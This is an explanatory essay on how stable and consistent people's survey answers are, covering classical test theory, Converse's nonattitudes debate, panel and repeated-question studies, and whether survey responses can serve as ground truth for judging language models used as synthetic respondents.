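# How stable and self-aware human opinions are, and whether survey answers can serve as ground truth

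## Survey answers, opinions and ground truth

In an opinion survey, many people answer the same question by choosing from a set of offered answers. Governments, newspapers and social scientists use the results to describe what the public thinks. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also used them to test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by comparing a model's answers with people's. Both uses treat a person's answer as their opinion.

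Suppose a pollster asks a woman whether her city should charge drivers to enter the centre. She would say yes on eight days out of ten and no on the other two, with nothing relevant having changed in between, and the pollster happens to ring on a "no" day. One language model, given a description of her, predicted "no", and a rival model predicted "yes". A researcher who checks the predictions against the survey file will mark the first right and the second wrong, although "yes" is the better guess for a day picked at random. Her opinion might be the "no" she gave, the "yes" she would usually give, or something like "four-fifths in favour", and the survey file doesn't show which.

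In 1959 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld imagined repeatedly asking a Mr. Brown, who is unsure how he feels about the United Nations, whether he is in favour of it, and brainwashing him after each answer. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002), in *Functional Thought Experiments*, explain why Lord and Novick used this story in their 1968 textbook on mental testing. Classical test theory, the standard account of error in psychological measurement, splits an observed answer O into a true score T and a random error E, so that O = T + E, and defines T as the average answer over many independent repetitions. An astronomer can measure the same planet many times, but people remember, learn and get tired, so their repeated answers are not independent. The imagined brainwashing makes them independent. Suppose a person asked on ten days says yes on eight of them, and that their true score is 0.8,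 with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Each yes is then 0.2 too high and each no 0.8 too low, and over the ten days the errors cancel.

Nobody can observe that 0.8 directly. The word "true" is also too strong, because T is only the average answer she would give to this question, asked in this way. T includes anything that pushes her answer in the same direction every time.

### From the question to the answer

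The usual explanation of why answers vary starts with the steps a person must take to answer a question. The respondent works out what the question is about, recalls things relevant to it, forms a judgment from them, and fits that judgment to one of the options offered. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988) set out these four steps for attitude questions in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, and *The Psychology of Survey Response* (Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski, 2000) gave what became the standard account.

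People can part ways over the meaning of a question without noticing. Wagner and Zeglovits (2014), in *Survey questions about party competence*, had 20 Austrians think aloud while they answered questions about how well parties dealt with political issues. Most understood the terms well enough. But "handling" an issue meant gathering information and respecting other people's positions to one interviewee, carrying out what a party had promised before the election to another, and cooperating across party lines to someone else. When such people name different parties, the disagreement may be about the word. (Twenty interviews can show that this happens, though not how often.)

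The questions that come just before can also change how people interpret a question. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure bill before the US Congress. Support was 12.5% after neutral questions and 27.5% after questions about inflation, apparently because the inflation questions led people to think the bill was an anti-inflation measure. The effect disappeared when the researchers asked about another unfamiliar issue and explained it in the question.

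A person with settled views can still give inconsistent answers, because nobody recalls everything they believe about an issue during an interview. Tourangeau and Rasinski argue that the sample people do recall leans towards whatever comes to mind most easily, which depends on things like how recently they thought of it and may have little to do with how much it matters to them.

Suppose the woman holds ten considerations about the charge, eight for it and two against. A consideration is any reason or feeling that inclines her one way when it comes to mind. If she answers from the first one that occurs to her, and each is equally likely to be first, she will say yes eight times in ten, and her views will be the same whether she says yes or no. If she waits until three have occurred to her and goes with the majority, she will say yes about 93 times in a hundred. So even the 0.8 probability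 of a yes depends on how long she thinks before she answers.

Wagner and Zeglovits describe a rival account in which people update an overall opinion as they receive new information and store that opinion, often without the reasons for it. They also cite research suggesting that people do both, sometimes using a stored opinion and sometimes searching their memory for an answer. Stored opinions should produce steadier answers than a new search each time, so answers should vary more on issues a person has rarely had reason to judge.

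Judgment also makes answers vary, because the respondent has to decide how much each thing she recalls counts and what to compare it with. A five-pound charge seems high compared with a bus fare but low compared with a day's parking. She then has to turn "mostly for it, but not on Sundays" into a yes or a no, and she may change her answer to avoid embarrassment or to stay consistent with her earlier answers.

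The four steps are an idealisation. Tourangeau acknowledged this in an early paper, one of the *Background Papers* by Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues, noting that a respondent may choose an answer before the interviewer has finished reading the question. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, describes how bored or tired people answer. Some go through all the steps carelessly. Others skip recall and judgment and pick whatever looks reasonable, which he calls strong satisficing. Such an answer is not based on the person's views on the matter. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, still found the four-step account productive, but accepted that it had neglected motives and the social side of an interview.

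### Stable answers that misrepresent the person

Survey researchers distinguish reliability from validity. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects lasting differences between people rather than chance. Validity is whether the question measures what its author means it to measure. A person may give the same answer next month even if the question isn't valid. The textbook chapter *Survey and Response Quality* warns that a perfectly reliable instrument can measure the wrong thing, which may be worse than having no measurement because it creates false confidence.

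A person can give the same survey answer each time without holding the opinion it expresses. For example, a man who agrees with nearly anything an interviewer reads out might agree in March and again in April that the government should spend less on defence, but he would also have agreed that it should spend more.

Many people are a little like him. Krosnick reports that, on average across seven studies, 22% of respondents agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while 10% disagreed with both. People's tendency to agree also persists for a while, correlating at about 0.75 with the same tendency a month later (1 would be a perfect match, 0 no relation), at 0.67 over four months and at 0.35 over four years. These correlations describe a tendency across many statements, so they don't show how many individual answers are empty. But they do mean that answers can be repeatable partly for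 reasons unrelated to the topic.

### Wavering, bias and disagreement

The man's habit is a systematic error, which pushes his answers the same way each time, whereas the woman's answers vary at random around an average. More data reduces only the random error. In a survey of ten thousand people, random errors largely cancel out, but if the wording makes everyone ten percentage points more likely to say yes, the estimate will be precise and about ten points too high.

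Surveying each person only once also cannot distinguish people who waver from people who disagree with each other. Here are three imaginary towns in which 80% of residents say yes to the congestion charge.

| Town | Yes in one survey | Change their answer when asked again | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavering: everyone would say yes eight times in ten | 80% | 32% | 0 |
| Mixed: half would say yes six times in ten, half always | 80% | 24% | 0.25 |
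| Divided: four-fifths always say yes, one-fifth always no | 80% | 0% | 1 |

The column on changed answers shows response instability, the share of people who answer the same question differently when asked again, even though nothing relevant has changed. The calculation assumes, as with Mr. Brown, that memory of the first answer doesn't affect the second. In the wavering town, the probability that a person switches from yes to no is 0.8 × 0.2, and the probability of switching from no to yes is the same, so the total probability of a changed answer is 0.32.

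Reliability is the share of the variance in answers that comes from differences between people's true scores. The rest of the variance is the average of T(1 − T), the scatter of each person's answers around her own true score T. With yes as 1 and no as 0, the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in every town. In the mixed town the true scores are 0.6 and 1, which have a variance of 0.04, so the reliability is 0.04 / 0.16 = 0.25.

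A politician who reads "80% in favour" would want to know whether she governs the divided town, where a fifth of residents are firm opponents, or the wavering town, where nobody has a firm view. Asking people again shows where a real public falls between the two, but not why their answers change. A vague question put to people with firm views could produce the same figures as a clear question put to people in two minds. The vague question would cause measurement error, a gap between the answer and the opinion that a better question might close. *Survey and Response Quality* argues that a substantial part of what researchers call measurement error is intrinsic stochasticity, randomness in the person answering that no redesign of the question would remove.

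### What "ground truth" assumes

In machine learning, ground truth is the record researchers use to judge whether a prediction is right. For a program that identifies birds in photographs, the ground truth is each bird's species, which an ornithologist can check. Researchers who use survey answers as ground truth assume that each respondent has one answer to give, that the question records it, and that this answer is what they wanted to know.

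The woman who says yes eight times in ten has no single answer to record, unless we decide to count her usual answer or her latest one. Some people may have no opinion to record at all. Krosnick cites studies going back to the 1940s in which respondents offered opinions on obscure or fictitious things. The man who agrees with everything may well have a view on defence spending, but we can't learn it from his answer. Which answer should count depends on the survey's purpose. If the city council wants to know how residents would vote in a referendum after six months of campaigning, a survey taken today doesn't measure that, even if it accurately records firm views.

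Researchers can sometimes check reports of fact against a second record. Krosnick describes work that compared people's claims to have voted with official records. A significant number of the claims did not match the records, though part of the mismatch came from mistakes in checking them. Opinions have no such record, so a researcher who doubts an answer about the congestion charge can only ask again, ask differently, or watch what the person does, and each of these methods has its own problems.

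### Surveys as the yardstick for language models

A synthetic respondent is a language model prompted or trained to answer a survey as a given person, or type of person, would. Surveys became the usual way to measure the opinions that models express after Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) used them in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. They chose surveys because subjective questions have no correct answers to score a model against, while polls provide topics chosen by experts, multiple-choice questions that are easy to put to a model, and answers from people in many social groups.

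Santurkar and colleagues' dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 questions from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. For each question, they calculated the share of the public, or of one of 60 demographic groups, that chose each option. They then measured how far these shares were from the probabilities that each of nine models of the time gave to the same options. Each person contributes one answer to this target, so the wavering, mixed and divided towns would all have produced the same target. Santurkar and colleagues called the dataset a probe and warned against optimising for it indiscriminately, partly because a perfect match with the American public might not be desirable.

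OpinionQA tests whether a model matches a population, which is different from matching individuals, and a model can get better at one while getting worse at the other. In the divided town, a model that predicts "yes" for everybody is right about 80% of the residents but wrongly implies that the town is unanimous. A model that predicts "yes" for a random 80% of residents and "no" for the rest reproduces the town's split but is right about only 68% of individuals. Later work therefore often scores the two separately, as *Survey Response Generation* (2025) does. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that models reproduced a group's spread of answers far better than they predicted individual members' answers.

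Suchecki and Florès (2026) measured the gap in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the recorded attributes of one real participant in the European Social Survey, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions in that person's place. The models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated average answer of people with the same profile. The real people's own answers correlated with that average at only 0.44, so the models' answers were more typical of each profile than the real people's were. The models' answers correlated at just 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the particular person they were standing in for.

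Some of that last shortfall may come from the people themselves, whose answers on one day would not perfectly predict their answers on another. Suchecki and Florès therefore treat each human answer as one noisy observation rather than as ground truth. They also checked a related result, that a person's profile accounts for far more of the variation in the models' answers than in people's, and found that it held at every level of human reliability they assumed, from 1 down to 0.5.

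Matching a population is harder when there is more than one question, because the combinations of answers have to match too. Suppose half a town wants both lower taxes and less public spending, and the other half wants neither. A synthetic population that splits evenly and independently on each question gets both percentages right, but half of its members hold a combination of views that nobody in the town holds. To catch this error, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, devised a measure that compares whole sets of answers. Their standard for success is how closely a second sample of real people would resemble the first. By that standard, they judged the synthetic populations they tested not yet adequate substitutes for human ones.

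## Panel studies: asking the same people again days, months or years later

In a panel study, researchers interview the same people again after days, months or years. They can't erase Mr. Brown's memory of the first interview, but they can wait until he has probably forgotten what he said. The drawback is that he may also have changed his mind by then.

The argument over unstable opinions began with the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 analysis of an American panel. The Survey Research Center at the University of Michigan had interviewed a national sample in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, so response instability was about 35%. Coin tosses would have produced 50% agreement. If the two sides were evenly matched and nobody's opinion had really changed, the reliability of such a question was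 only about 0.3.

*Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reviews the dispute over whether real changes of opinion explain the unstable answers, and gives Converse's reasons for rejecting that explanation. First, the national percentages barely moved, so if many people had changed their minds, the changes in each direction would have had to cancel almost exactly. Second, people's answers in 1956 predicted their answers in 1960 about as well as their answers in 1958 did. Steady change would have made the 1956 answers worse predictors. If it alone had lowered the two-year correlation to 0.4, the four-year correlation should have been about 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

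### The black and white model

Converse proposed that on any issue some people have a fixed opinion and the rest have none. People without an opinion still answer, perhaps out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant, but their answers are random. He called such answers nonattitudes.

Suppose that of 1,000 people, 200 have fixed opinions, split evenly between two sides, and the other 800 pick a side at random, with equal odds, at every interview. Between the first two interviews, about 400 of the 800 switch sides and about 400 repeat their answer by chance. Everyone who switched is answering at random, so the correlation between their second and third answers is 0. The 600 who didn't switch are the 200 with fixed opinions and 400 who answer at random. At the third interview, all of the 200 and about half of the 400 repeat their answer. That makes about 400 of the 600, which gives a correlation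 of 0.33 between their second and third answers.

Converse tested the model on whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business, the question where he thought the model most likely to hold. Most people had little reason to think about this issue, and little in the news of those years was likely to change the minds of those who had. For the real panel, the model predicted a correlation of 0 among the switchers and 0.47 among the rest, and the actual figures were 0.004 and 0.49. The model fitted the other questions less well, and Converse attributed this to a small third group who had genuinely changed sides.

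This near-perfect fit is weaker evidence than it seems. Someone whose probability of saying yes is the same at all three interviews is as likely to answer "yes, no, yes" as "no, yes, yes", because both sequences contain two yeses and one no. So if everyone is like this, the second answer doesn't help predict the third among people who switched between the first two interviews, however much the probability varies from person to person.

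The rest of the pattern could also arise without coin-tossers. Suppose the 1,000 people's probabilities of answering yes were spread evenly from 0.11 to 0.89, so nobody had a fixed opinion but most people leaned towards yes or no. About 400 would switch between the first two interviews, and about 400 of the other 600 would repeat their answer at the third. The fit is good evidence that few opinions on this question drifted between 1956 and 1960, but it can't show that the people who switched had no opinion.

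Converse saw a version of this objection and granted in a footnote that people exactly torn over the question would also answer at random. But he thought it absurd that one question could leave some people certain and everyone else exactly torn. He added that the data could be explained without people in between, with probabilities such as 0.6 or 0.8, which is true, but the data don't exclude them. Erikson (1979), in *The SRC Panel Data and Mass Political Attitudes*, also pointed out that "nonattitude" is technically a misnomer. On power and housing, the model gives people without opinions a 0.586 probability of a favourable answer, and classical test theory would count that as their true score.

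Converse estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on power and housing. In a 1974 critique, the political scientists John Pierce and Douglas Rose broke down the other 80%. Of about 1,100 people who gave all three interviews, some 500 said at least once that they had no opinion or didn't know, and another 140 said at least once that it depended. About 460 took a side every time. Converse's model classed just over 200 of these as having a real opinion and about 250, under a quarter of the panel, as taking sides without one. The rest of the 80% had admitted some doubt, and "it depends" may well be an opinion.

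### Vague questions

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalysed the same panel and attributed the instability of people's answers to the questions. In his model, each person has a position on the issue, but the question and answer options are vague, so the recorded answer is somewhere near that position.

Suppose half the variation in answers reflects lasting differences between people, so that reliability is 0.5. Suppose also that opinions hardly change, so that people's true positions two years apart correlate at 0.96. The observed correlation is the product, 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.48. Over four years the true positions correlate at 0.96 × 0.96, or about 0.92, and the observed correlation is 0.46. Nearly all the loss comes from noise in the answers, which halves the correlation however long the gap between interviews. This explains why Converse's four-year correlations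 were about as high as his two-year ones.

With three interviews, a researcher can estimate both reliability and true stability from the observed correlations. Multiplying the two correlations between neighbouring interviews and dividing by the correlation between the first and the last gives the reliability, here 0.48 × 0.48 / 0.46 = 0.50. True stability from one interview to the next is then 0.46 / 0.48 = 0.96. The sociologist David Heise published this method in 1969. It assumes that the question is equally reliable each time and that errors at one interview are unrelated to errors at the next. Achen also used the three interviews to separate error from change, with somewhat different assumptions, and concluded that vague questions accounted for nearly all the inconsistency. Erikson estimated that true opinions correlated at 0.84 on average over four years. He noted that even this would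 compound to only 0.25 over 32 years, so people could still change their views a great deal in a lifetime.

In these calculations, "error" means everything that doesn't last from one interview to the next. With the 800 coin-tossers and 200 people with opinions, every pair of interviews correlates at 0.2, so Heise's method gives a reliability of 0.2 × 0.2 / 0.2 = 0.2 and a perfect true stability of 1. The coin-tossers count as stable because their true score is always 0.5. The results would suggest that the public has stable opinions measured by a very unreliable question, even though four in five people have no opinion at all.

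To decide between Converse and Achen, we therefore need to know who gives the unstable answers. Vague questions should affect everyone to a similar degree, whereas a lack of opinions should cause the most instability among people who know and care little about politics. Achen found only slight differences between kinds of people. Erikson's estimates of error were, if anything, slightly larger for politically sophisticated respondents.

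Converse, however, found that when people had brought up an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview, their answers on that issue were nearly as stable as party loyalties. The two sets of findings are compatible if each person follows only one or two issues. Erikson allowed for this possibility, since a general measure of political sophistication would miss such narrow interests.

Pierce and Rose objected on different grounds, arguing that an attitude is a range of acceptable positions and not a single point. A man whose view of public power is "it depends" might lean slightly towards yes in one interview because of a news story, and slightly towards no in the next because his mood has changed. If the researcher records only which side he chose, this looks like a complete reversal.

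The number of people who appear to change also depends on how finely the researcher divides the answers. Pierce and Rose found that 39% of the panel changed their answer on a five-step scale of party identification between 1956 and 1958. Only 20% changed if strength of attachment was ignored, and only 5% of those who named a party both times had moved between Democrat and Republican. The 39% is therefore not good evidence that Americans had no party loyalties.

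Smith accepts the distinction between an attitude and the answer that expresses it. He objects that Pierce and Rose assumed the attitude was steady, which was the point in dispute, and then explained all the variation in answers as movement around it. In his view, attitudes shade into nonattitudes by degrees, so people can't all be sorted into those who have fixed opinions and those who answer at random. Some don't know what the question refers to, some form a sincere view on the spot, and some have thought about the matter before but only in a weak or confused way.

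### Averaging many questions

A researcher who suspects that the questions make opinions look unstable can average the answers to several of them, because random errors tend to cancel out. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder did this in 2008, using averages of more than 20 questions on broad areas such as economic policy. The averages were much more stable than the single answers, and they concluded that stable policy opinions were widespread. Political knowledge made only a modest difference, with the correlations for well-informed and poorly informed people differing by 0.15 on average.

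Sean Freeder, Gabriel Lenz and Shad Turney checked this result in a 2019 study that forms the first chapter of Turney's *Party Placement Knowledge and the Nature of Mass Belief Systems* (2021). In an American panel interviewed in 1972 and 1976, answers to single economic questions had an average correlation of 0.43 between the two interviews, and the average of four questions had a correlation of 0.61. So averaging does increase stability, but this isn't evidence that vague questions caused the instability. Averaging reduces randomness from any source, including guesses and the passing considerations that Zaller and Feldman blame for unstable answers.

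Averaging answers to several questions can also remove the opinion the researcher wanted to measure. Suppose a lasting general leaning explains 30% of the variance in answers to each question about government spending, chance explains the other 70%, and nobody has a lasting view about schools or housing in particular. If people answered one question twice, their answers would correlate at 0.30. The average of four questions would correlate at 0.63, and the average of 25 at 0.91. The public's opinions would then look very stable, even though only the general leaning was.

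That leaning is real, and it may be all someone needs to predict which way people will vote. It is much weaker evidence of what a particular person thinks of a particular housing policy. Freeder, Lenz and Turney note that the single question on party identification is about as stable as a 25-question average, with a typical correlation of 0.75 to 0.85 between interviews. They doubt that measurement error alone could explain why one question is as stable as 25 averaged together.

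### Knowing what goes with what

Converse thought many people didn't know "what goes with what", meaning which policy positions usually go together, such as the ones that make up a typical liberal or conservative outlook. Freeder, Lenz and Turney suspected that earlier tests had found little effect of knowledge because those tests measured general knowledge of politics instead of knowledge of what goes with what.

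The analysis used panels in which people placed themselves and the parties or candidates on each policy scale. People counted as knowing the positions on an issue if they put the Democrat to the left of the Republican (or, in Britain, Labour to the left of the Conservatives) in both interviews. In the 1972–76 panel, the average of a person's answers to the four economic questions correlated at 0.88 between interviews among people who placed the candidates correctly on all four, and at only 0.36 among people who got none right. Averaged across the panels with four economic questions, the correlations were 0.82 and 0.34. Averaging over more questions barely raised the correlation among people who knew none of the positions.

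Freeder, Lenz and Turney also reexamined a 25-question economic scale that Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder had used. Over four years, people's scores correlated at 0.86 among the fifth who knew most about politics, but only 0.52 among the fifth who knew least. Everyone answered the same questions, so vague wording can't easily explain the gap unless it affects uninformed people far more than informed ones.

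The same person tended to be more stable on issues where they knew the parties' positions than on issues where they didn't. Knowing the positions raised the chance of staying on the same side by about 12 percentage points. This difference within individuals suggests that the link between knowledge and stability is not only due to some people paying more attention to surveys and so doing better at both tasks.

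Stability also depended on whether people agreed with their party. On most issues, people who knew where the parties stood but disagreed with their own had very unstable views. The exceptions included abortion, marijuana and busing to desegregate schools, where even people who disagreed with their party had stable views. Freeder, Lenz and Turney first estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans had at least moderately stable views, based on how many knew the parties' positions. They lowered the estimate to between 20% and 40% because only 70% to 80% of people who knew the positions on an issue also agreed with their party.

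That last step is open to doubt, because ordinary measurement error could make people who disagree with their party look unstable. Suppose 100 people have fixed opinions, 80 agreeing with their party and 20 disagreeing, and each has a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer at each interview. At the first interview, 74 will seem to agree and 26 to disagree, but 8 of those 26 actually agree, and most of them will say so next time. On average, 9 of the 26 apparent dissenters (35%) will switch sides at the second interview, compared with 9 of the 74 apparent loyalists (12%), even though nobody has changed their mind.

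The scales may also be part of the problem. In a later chapter, Turney reports interviews with students who were confused by seven-point policy scales with labels only at the ends. People who misread such a scale could misplace both the parties and themselves, which would make them seem ignorant and their opinions unstable. When he tested a different format, less educated people did moderately better at placing the parties. But most of the ignorance remained, so confusion about the scale probably explains only a small part of it.

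I think the evidence on knowledge is therefore stronger than the evidence on agreement, and that 25% to 50% is the safer estimate for the United States.

People may also give stable answers because they follow their party. Some people choose a party because of an issue they care about, while others adopt whatever position their party holds. Freeder, Lenz and Turney suspect that such following is widespread. In a panel, a follower's answer will look like a settled opinion for as long as the party's position doesn't change.

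### Reliability in the General Social Survey

The General Social Survey, a long-running national survey of American adults, has also interviewed some respondents several times. Alwin and Krosnick (1991), in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, estimated reliability for 96 attitude questions from five panels, two of them from this survey. They describe three sources of random error, which may operate together: some people have no attitude, some have mixed or unclear feelings, and some know how they feel but can't tell which of the offered answers matches their view.

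Older people and people with less schooling gave the least reliable answers, so a reliability figure for the whole country can be too high for some groups and too low for others. Answers also tended to be more reliable when a numbered scale had more verbal labels.

In later work on three General Social Survey panels, Alwin estimated reliability at around 0.85 for factual questions and around 0.66 for other questions, with some as low as 0.52. For a yes-or-no question with evenly balanced answers, a reliability of 0.66 means that about 17% of people would change their answer if asked again, even if nobody's opinion had changed.

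Nepaul and Stern (2026), in *A Dynamic Discrete Choice Approach to Attitude Stability and Constraint*, used four of the survey's panels to divide the variation in answers between lasting differences among people and "shocks", meaning anything that temporarily pushes a person's answer away from its usual level. Lasting differences, which come from traits that change rarely or never, accounted for 59.5% of the variation in party identification. Shocks accounted for 66% to 82% of the variation in attitudes to immigration and to military, welfare and environmental spending. Attitudes to immigration were the least stable of these four issues.

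These results support Converse's description of people's answers on issues as unstable, but they don't show why the answers change. Nepaul and Stern say the shocks may combine random measurement error, changes in the considerations people have in mind, and differences in how people turn the same attitude into an answer. They estimate that a typical shock loses half its effect in about a month. Since the panels' interviews were roughly two years apart, that estimate depends heavily on the model's assumption about how shocks fade.

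### Moral judgments over two weeks

People may waver unusually easily on political questions, because most have little say over foreign aid or public housing. Kyle Boerstler and colleagues tested a more personal kind of judgment in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024). They described pairs of patients who both needed the only available kidney, and asked people which patient should receive it. Participants answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, and only the order of presentation varied.

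On the controversial cases, people changed their answers around 10% to 18% of the time on average. Changes were more common when people found the decision hard or took longer over it. Two weeks is little time for a person's moral outlook to change, and choosing between two patients doesn't require knowing where the political parties stand. People who found a case hard were presumably thinking about it, so a changed answer here seems more likely to mean that they found the options closely balanced than that they had no opinion.

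### Change, error and missing opinions

Suppose the woman from the congestion-charge example says yes in March, no in May and yes in July. This panel record is consistent with three explanations. She may have turned against the charge after a month of bus strikes and later come to support it again. She may have taken "the centre" to mean a larger area in May. Or she may never have thought about the charge and answered at random each time.

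Interviewing the same people three times can reveal slow, lasting change, because such change makes answers further apart in time agree less, but it can't reveal a change that comes and goes between interviews.

Shorter gaps leave less time for real change, which is one advantage of retesting people after two weeks, as Park and colleagues did, or repeating a question within minutes, as Jenke and King did. But when the gap is short, people's memory of their first answer makes them look more stable than they are.

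Researchers can also try to remove people without opinions by offering "don't know" as an answer. Smith reports that this typically raises the share who choose it by 20 to 25 percentage points. In a 1978 General Social Survey experiment that asked people how liberal or conservative they were, the share rose from 4.7% to 22.4%. If guesses by people without opinions caused most of the instability, the remaining answers should be clearly more reliable. But Alwin and Krosnick found that questions with a "don't know" option were no more reliable than questions without one. Either many people without opinions still guess when they are offered "don't know", or much of the instability comes from people who do have something in mind when they answer.

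## Experiments that repeat an identical question within minutes

Repeating a question within minutes leaves little time for opinions to change, but respondents may remember their first answer and repeat it. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* by repeating a question that is hard to remember.

Their surveys were conjoint experiments, in which people choose between two profiles, such as two candidates, two immigrants or two housing developments. Each profile lists several attributes, which the researcher varies at random. In conference slides for *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, King (2026) gives the example of two candidates for the US House of Representatives. One is a 52-year-old Hispanic Republican who is divorced and pro-life, and 70% of the public view her favourably. The other is a 60-year-old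 Asian American Democrat who is married and pro-choice, with a favourability rating of 34%. The full table compares them on 13 attributes.

Each person made five choices of this kind and then a sixth, which repeated the first with the two columns swapped. Clayton and colleagues did this with new versions of eight published experiments, giving two of them to each of 3,289 Americans. Among people who passed an attention check, 73.0% to 80.7% chose the same profile both times, depending on the experiment, and the average was 77%. Choosing at random would have produced 50%.

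### Three assumptions

Changes in people's answers measure response instability only if nothing relevant happened between the two questions, people didn't remember the first one, and those who dropped out were as stable as those who stayed. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, point out that the first two conditions conflict in a panel study, since a longer gap makes people more likely to forget the first question but allows more time for something relevant to happen. When both questions are in one short survey, the world hardly changes between them and almost nobody drops out.

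The assumption about memory needs more support. None of the 9,472 people in Clayton and colleagues' surveys mentioned seeing a repeated question, even when asked to explain their choice in their own words, but some may have noticed without mentioning it. Jenke and King's *Supplementary Appendix* (2026) describes a survey that asked 106 people directly whether they had seen the candidates before and which one they had preferred. Those who said they remembered were no better at recalling their choice than those who said they didn't.

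Another survey, of 208 people, found little difference between repeating a choice straight away and repeating it after one, two or three other choices. Both surveys were small. If some people remembered their first choice and repeated it to be consistent, the experiments would understate how unstable people's choices are.

### How often people change their answers

Jenke and King ran 59 surveys, mostly with this design, and estimated instability in 53 of them. On average, 23.0% of people changed their answer.

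Jenke and King compare this with a 1948 panel study in Elmira, New York, which asked people about their vote twice, a month apart. They calculated a range for instability instead of a single figure because some people dropped out. The range was 11% to 33%, with a midpoint of 22%, and they conclude that instability has barely changed in 75 years.

The midpoint is weak evidence for that. If the lower limit assumes that none of the dropouts would have changed their answer and the upper limit assumes that all of them would have, then 22% of people dropped out, and the midpoint assumes that half of them would have changed. Among the 78% who answered both times, only about 14% (11 in 78) changed. A month in an election year is also long enough for some people to really change their minds.

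King's slides give about 25% as the figure to expect for any nontrivial question with two possible answers. Clayton and colleagues' results suggest that this generalization is too broad. They asked people to choose between candidates and to answer ordinary questions about their party, the size of government and affirmative action, then repeated everything with the same people about a week later. People chose the same candidate 79.5% of the time, but repeated their answers to the ordinary questions 86.7% to 97.4% of the time.

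Memory may explain some of the gap, since a short question is easier to remember than a table of attributes. But respondents also have to form an opinion of two invented candidates on the spot, whereas they may have made up their minds about affirmative action years ago. An instability of 23% is therefore probably too high an estimate for familiar political questions with two simple answers.

### Better wording

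If poor questions caused most of the instability, better ones should reduce it. Jenke and King tested this with four questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters that had introduced improved versions of them in 2008. For example, the old question on defence spending asked people to place themselves on a seven-point scale labelled only at the ends. The new one asked whether the government should spend more, less or about the same, and then how much more or less.

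Instability rose slightly for two of the questions and fell by slightly more for the other two, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Jenke and King also found no significant effect from priming (using an earlier question to bring something to mind). Wording such as "Which candidate do you not dislike the most?" did increase instability, but they had never seen a real survey question that confusing.

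Better wording can make answers more accurate without making them more consistent. Poor wording can bias both of a person's answers in the same direction, and removing that bias may not change how often the two answers contradict each other.

However, the wording tests were too small to show that wording hardly matters. Each had between 106 and 120 people, split between the old and new versions. Even if only a quarter of people changed their answers, the margin of error on the difference between versions would be about ±16 percentage points. If a new wording cut the share of people who changed their answers from 25% to 15%, a test of this size would usually have missed it. Pooling the four tests would still leave a margin of about ±8 points.

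### Randomness in the person who answers

Jenke and King propose that much of the instability is intrinsic stochasticity, or randomness in the person who answers. They think most of it can't be explained by people lacking opinions, as Converse argued, or by vague questions, as Achen argued. They compare a survey to a CT scan. Two scans of the same patient would differ even with a perfect scanner, because the patient's heart beats and lungs move.

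Whether a person's answers vary depends on how she turns what she believes into a choice. Suppose the woman from the congestion-charge example thinks there is a 75% chance that the charge would be good for her. Jenke and King describe three ways she might decide:

- **Deterministic choice:** she picks whichever answer is more likely to be right, so she says yes every time.
- **Random utility:** she follows the same rule, but something randomly nudges her estimate just before she answers. A nudge of up to 20 percentage points can't take her below 50%, so she still always says yes. If the nudge can be anything up to 50 points in either direction, with every size equally likely, she will fall below 50% and say no a quarter of the time.
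- **Probability matching:** she says yes 75% of the time and no 25% of the time, even though her estimate never moves.

Probability matching is a poor strategy. She would be right 75% of the time if she always said yes, but only 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time if she matched. Even so, Jenke and King cite many experiments in which people match probabilities, as do pigeons, fish and bees.

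We can calculate how often she will change her answer without knowing which process produced it. If she says yes with probability p each time, and her first answer doesn't affect her second, her expected instability is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p, or 2p(1 − p), by the same calculation as for the wavering town.

| Probability of yes, p | Calculation | Chance of a changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 50% |
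| 0.8 | 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 | 32% |
| 0.95 | 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 | 9.5% |

So even someone who would say yes 19 times out of 20 will contradict herself in nearly one pair of answers in ten. If choice is deterministic, p is always 0 or 1, and the formula gives a contradiction rate of zero.

A population's instability is the average of 2p(1 − p) across its members, so very different populations can have the same instability. It would be 23% if everyone had an 87% chance of choosing their favourite answer, but also if 46% of people tossed a coin and the other 54% always gave the same answer. The second case is close to what Converse proposed.

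### Telling people the odds

Jenke and King tried to remove both missing opinions and vague questions by telling people what to believe. In one experiment, 215 people voted for four offices, each with a candidate A and a candidate B. Jenke and King told them that, for each office, A had a three in four chance of being better "for you and the country", and B had a one in four chance. People knew nothing else about the candidates.

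Voting for A all four times gives the best chance of choosing well, but 45% of people voted for A some of the time and B the rest. In eight experiments on how people decide, Jenke and King classified an average of 50.5% of people as choosing randomly, with results ranging from 45% to 66%. In two of the experiments, they first checked that people understood the odds and corrected those who didn't.

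If everyone matched probabilities, even more people would mix their choices. About 32% would choose A all four times (0.75 to the fourth power), 0.4% would choose B all four times, and the remaining 68% would mix. We would see the first experiment's 45% if about two-thirds of people matched probabilities and the rest always chose the same candidate.

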